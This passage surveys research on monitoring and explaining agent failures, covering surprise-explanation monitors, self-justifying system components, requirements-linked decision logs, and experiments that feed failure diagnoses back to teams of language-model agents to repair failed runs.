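The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid with seven trees, five archers and up to six traps. The agent could see an archer or a trap only by facing it and performing a sensing action. There were 50 random problems at each of four difficulty levels, with zero, two, four or six traps, and the score depended on how many trees the agent harvested in three lives. One agent used monitors, a second explained the surprise and chose a goal but did not keep checking, and a third ignored surprises and kept collecting wood.

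Without traps, the two explaining agents did about equally well, because their first guess, the archer, was right. With more traps, the agent with monitors did better. With six traps, the agent that explained but did not keep checking did slightly worse than the one that ignored the surprise, because it wasted time hunting archers and often died before it reached the real problem.

The last difference was small, but it shows how an unchecked explanation can do harm. The test also favored the monitors, because the true cause was always one of the two explanations. If Steve were losing health from hunger, he would rule out both explanations and abandon gₐ until his health again changed in a way he didn't expect.

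### Monitoring explanations of a teammate's action

This test used a single agent that only had to check whether something was on a nearby tile. Suppose instead that robot B finds the shelf empty and considers two explanations: the lift has broken down, or the dispatcher has sent robot A elsewhere. B cannot see the lift or the dispatcher's orders, so its monitors would need messages from someone who can. B cannot observe A's intentions either, so it can only check their expected effects, such as A's next destination.

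A teammate may also solve the problem first. Suppose the lift broke down, and A called an engineer who repaired it. B now learns that the lift works. The algorithm would drop the lift explanation and move on to the dispatcher, although the explanation was correct and nothing remains to be done. A monitor for teams must distinguish a condition that never held from one that a teammate has changed. The robots also have to agree on who acts, or both may call the engineer.

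*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents should be able to demand accounts of each other's actions. It adopts a sequence from research on human organisations, in which one party gives information and the other questions it and then reaches a judgement. The agent that asked can punish the other, require corrective behaviour or send it a new plan. For example, robot A might reply that the dispatcher needs it elsewhere until noon, which would give robot B a fact and a time to monitor. B would still need some way to check A's account, because A may be mistaken. The paper sets out a research agenda and has not tested the idea.

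### Parts that have to justify their outputs

A monitor can also require a justification before anything surprising happens. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) describes a monitor that judges whether another system's output is reasonable and explains its judgment, without needing access to that system's inner workings.

The monitor first converts the output into a standard format. For a description of a scene, it looks up the concepts in a database of common knowledge. For a driving plan, it records the intended movement, the traffic light and any pedestrians. A reasoning program then applies a set of rules and records which ones led to its judgement. For driving, the rules come from the Massachusetts driving manual. Finally, the monitor turns those rules into a readable explanation. If a car planned to drive forward at a red light, for example, the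 explanation would cite the rule about red lights.

The monitor correctly judged 82 per cent of a set of 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable scene descriptions. It judged all 24 driving plans correctly, but these were only the combinations of four light settings, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin and Kagal expect lower accuracy with the more complicated rules that real driving needs. They also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings give little evidence about whether the explanations would help anybody find a fault.

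In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin puts such a monitor around every part of a machine, including the planner. Another program compares the justifications and treats a conflict between them as a sign of error. For example, a self-driving car's camera system may report a bicycle while another sensor measures an object the size of a lorry. Each report could pass its own check, but they cannot both be right. A priority list then determines how to resolve the conflict.

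Gilpin tested the design on simulated driving failures and on real driving data to which she added errors by scrambling image labels and distorting the measured sizes of objects. Comparing the justifications reduced both false alarms and missed errors. She also used the method to explain a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, and users gave the explanations an average score of 3.97.

The same arrangement could work for a team. Robot A may cite its empty tray as evidence that it delivered a parcel, while robot B reports an empty shelf. As with the helicopter pilots, comparing the two accounts cannot show which is right or reveal an error that both share. A priority list can settle the disagreement, but it does so by rank instead of evidence.

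### Checking decisions against requirements

An agent's reasons can fully explain behaviour that its designers never wanted. *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2025) therefore links every decision to a written requirement. In the paper's example, an agent has three ways to get coffee. One requirement allows it to use the kitchen if it believes a staff card is available when it adopts the goal of getting coffee. The others allow it to go to an office if it believes Ann is there, or to a shop if it believes it has money.

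Whenever the agent makes a decision, it records what triggered the decision, the beliefs it consulted, the criteria it applied and the action it took. It sends the record through OpenTelemetry, a standard tool that companies already use to monitor software. If a user asks why the agent chose the kitchen, the explanation program

1. finds the record of that decision;
2. reads the identifier of the requirement in it;
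3. looks up the requirement;
4. checks a report on whether the decision complied with it;
5. writes an answer from all of this.

The answer is that the agent believed it had a card, had no money and could not find Ann in her office, so the kitchen requirement applied. A separate module checks decisions continuously, without being asked. It could raise an alarm if the agent chose the shop while believing it had no money.

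Rodriguez and colleagues report that the system detected a range of errors they had planted in the coffee agent. The system cannot detect a false belief, because an agent that wrongly believes it has a card still complies with the requirement when it goes to the kitchen. It also relies on the agent having based its decision on the recorded beliefs and criteria, which is uncertain for language models.

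### Systems that explain their own mismatches

Sometimes two systems disagree because one has information that the other lacks. In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026), the control system of a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead because the wind is too strong. The turbine has to tell the control system which of its own assumptions caused the mismatch.

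Let M describe how both systems can behave, P the control system's orders and C the requirement that the turbine should end in the state the control system expects. T contains the turbine's own assumptions, such as "the wind is faster than 100 metres per second" and "in such wind, the blades must adjust". If all of these together are contradictory, an explanation is a minimal set E ⊆ T such that

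M ∧ P ∧ C ∧ (T − E)

is free of contradiction. To find one, a logic solver returns a group of conflicting assumptions, and the program removes the one with the highest weight. It repeats this until the contradiction disappears. In the example, it removes the assumption about the wind speed and reports strong wind as the explanation.

Removing the rule about adjusting the blades would also resolve the contradiction, so the explanation depends on weights that a designer has chosen. This matters if anybody uses the explanation to decide what to change. In a second example, a car stops for a pedestrian although a traffic controller has told it to proceed. Dropping the rule that cars stop for pedestrians would restore the expected behaviour, but it would put pedestrians in serious danger.

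The program found the right explanation in all the tests. It took 0.22 seconds for a turbine with 10 states, but 71.52 seconds for one with 31 states and longer sequences of actions. Adding systems of the same size increased the time much less, and ten cars took 0.60 seconds. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider the method too slow for use in real time and suggest preparing explanations for expected problems in advance. Those explanations would not cover unforeseen mismatches.

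### Giving a team its diagnosis

Researchers can test a diagnosis of why a team of language models failed by giving it to the team and counting how many failed tasks then succeed. Qi and colleagues found in a 2026 survey that work on failure attribution was still only weakly connected to repair. Several experiments have since begun to connect the two, and the most informative ones also reran the team without a diagnosis for comparison.

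In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by three kinds of agent team working mostly on web tasks. Their method checks for four symptoms: a broken constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved technical problem, and a mismatch between plan, action and result. When it finds one, it restores the run to just before the suspicious step and adds an instruction suited to the symptom.

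| Method | Attempts allowed | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after the team reflects on its mistakes | 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain full rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart with a symptom and an instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

General criticism was worse than no diagnosis, while a specific diagnosis repaired almost three times as many runs as three plain attempts. The experiment does not show whether the choice of step or the instruction made the difference, because only the method with a specific diagnosis had them, and it had both. The experiment also covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often the method would disrupt a run that was going well.

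A successful rerun does not prove that the original problem has gone. In one task, a team of agents had to calculate how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It never found the weather data. In a plain rerun, it guessed 30 per cent from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted this answer. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of them failed at least once.

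*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) made a closer comparison by restarting each run from the same error, once with the step unchanged and once with it corrected. The study used errors that had not decided the outcome by themselves. Errors of this kind also occurred in 54.3 per cent of successful runs. The table shows how many failed runs then succeeded, from samples of 50 per team.

| Team and task | Step unchanged | Step corrected |
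|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school maths (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, research questions | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Only the first four differences are clearly larger than chance. Even those may overstate the value of the diagnosis, because a different language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections. A better model can correct a step on an exam question by working out the answer itself.

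*DoVer* treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis, edits the plan or message at the suspected step and runs the team again from there. This succeeded in 49.0 per cent of attempts on GSMPlus with a MathChat team, and in 17.6 to 27.5 per cent on harder tasks with Magentic-One. Its main results include no comparison with rerunning the team without an edit. Huang and colleagues used different runs and models, but their figure of 42.1 per cent for unchanged steps suggests that many of the successes on GSMPlus came from running the team again, not from the diagnosis.

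A diagnosis can also state which requirement the team has not yet met, instead of who made a mistake. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the results a task needs and checks each one during the run. In one example, a team plans a trip with a budget of $3,000 but chooses lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, and has the team search for lodging for at most $2,280.

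On 9,000 tasks across 30 applications, Dittany raised the success rate from 58.01 to 84.76 per cent. Rerunning tasks after reflection reached 63.48 per cent, and continuing from an earlier point reached 58.21 per cent. Dittany repaired 2,838 of the 3,779 tasks that the unaided teams failed, but it failed 431 tasks that they had completed, about one in twelve of their successes. The gain comes from the whole system of checks and repairs, to which developers can add their own checks for particular applications.

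### Does a better explanation lead to a better repair?

The case for using explanations in this way can be set out as an argument:

1. The explanation identifies what really went wrong.
2. Correcting it can still save the task.
3. The agents can work out the right correction from the explanation and are able to carry it out.
4. They stick to the correction until the task is finished.
5. Without the explanation, they would have recovered less often.
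6. Therefore, better explanations lead to more successful repairs.

Explanations of failed runs often miss the real cause, and even the best methods find the decisive step in only about half of the runs on a standard benchmark. A plausible explanation can hide these errors. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to trace how errors spread through 270 failed runs by single agents that work with images. The best system scored 84.92 out of 100 for whether the evidence supported the links it proposed, but only 15.04 for finding the right events and 2.91 for connecting them correctly. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that once a coding agent commits to a wrong diagnosis, further attempts at repair are unlikely to help.

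Whether a correction can still save a run depends heavily on the task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applied a known correct repair at different points in recorded runs. The share of runs that could be recovered ranged from 7.6 per cent for a coding agent to 87.4 per cent for a telephone company's service agent, although the low figure depends on how one interprets the coding repair. Where few runs are recoverable, even a perfect explanation comes too late, and only an earlier alarm would help.

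The evidence is most divided on whether agents can use an explanation to correct their mistakes. *LEAF* (2026) gave robot agents increasingly detailed feedback about the same failed attempts and concluded that diagnosis was the main obstacle for the strongest models, which supports using explanations to correct agents. But *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) found that naming the location of an error and the wrong value hardly helped in 50 text-based games. Adding a list of permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 percentage points compared with ordinary error messages.

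More detail about the cause may add little once the diagnosis is correct. Zhao, Gu and colleagues gave five models either a short, correct diagnosis or a longer one that also included the evidence and the chain of consequences. The longer version raised recovery only from 30.89 to 31.93 per cent. It helped more when the diagnosis depended on images (by 2.48 points) and slightly reduced recovery when text was enough. Both versions were correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how much having a diagnosis helps.

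Agents may also lack the means to carry out a correction. About half of DoVer's attempts on the harder tasks were inconclusive, often because an agent did not follow the new instruction. One browsing agent was told to go straight to the bottom of a page but could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers gave it a command for this and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of these cases. The developers learned from the failed repair what the agent was missing.

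Agents that understand a correction may not keep to it. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave single agents a diagnosis of their mistake at the start of a new attempt and checked when they first went against it. After five tool calls, 71 per cent were still following it, and by the thirteenth, fewer than half were. The researchers then added a monitor that reminded agents of the correction when they stopped following it. Of 123 failed tasks, plain retries repaired 53, the diagnosis alone repaired 74, and the diagnosis with the monitor repaired 85. This is good evidence for continuing to monitor an agent after explaining its mistake, though almost all of the monitor's benefit came from banking tasks, which needed the longest runs.

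The advantage of a diagnosis over a plain retry also varies with the task. In the same experiment, plain retries repaired 23 of 26 failed shopping tasks and the diagnosis repaired 24, but on 83 failed banking tasks, plain retries repaired 22 and the diagnosis repaired 39. An explanation can save effort even when it does not raise the success rate. In *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026), a system that used a diagnosis to choose among recovery strategies was about as accurate as one that searched all of them, but had to consider only a tenth as many.
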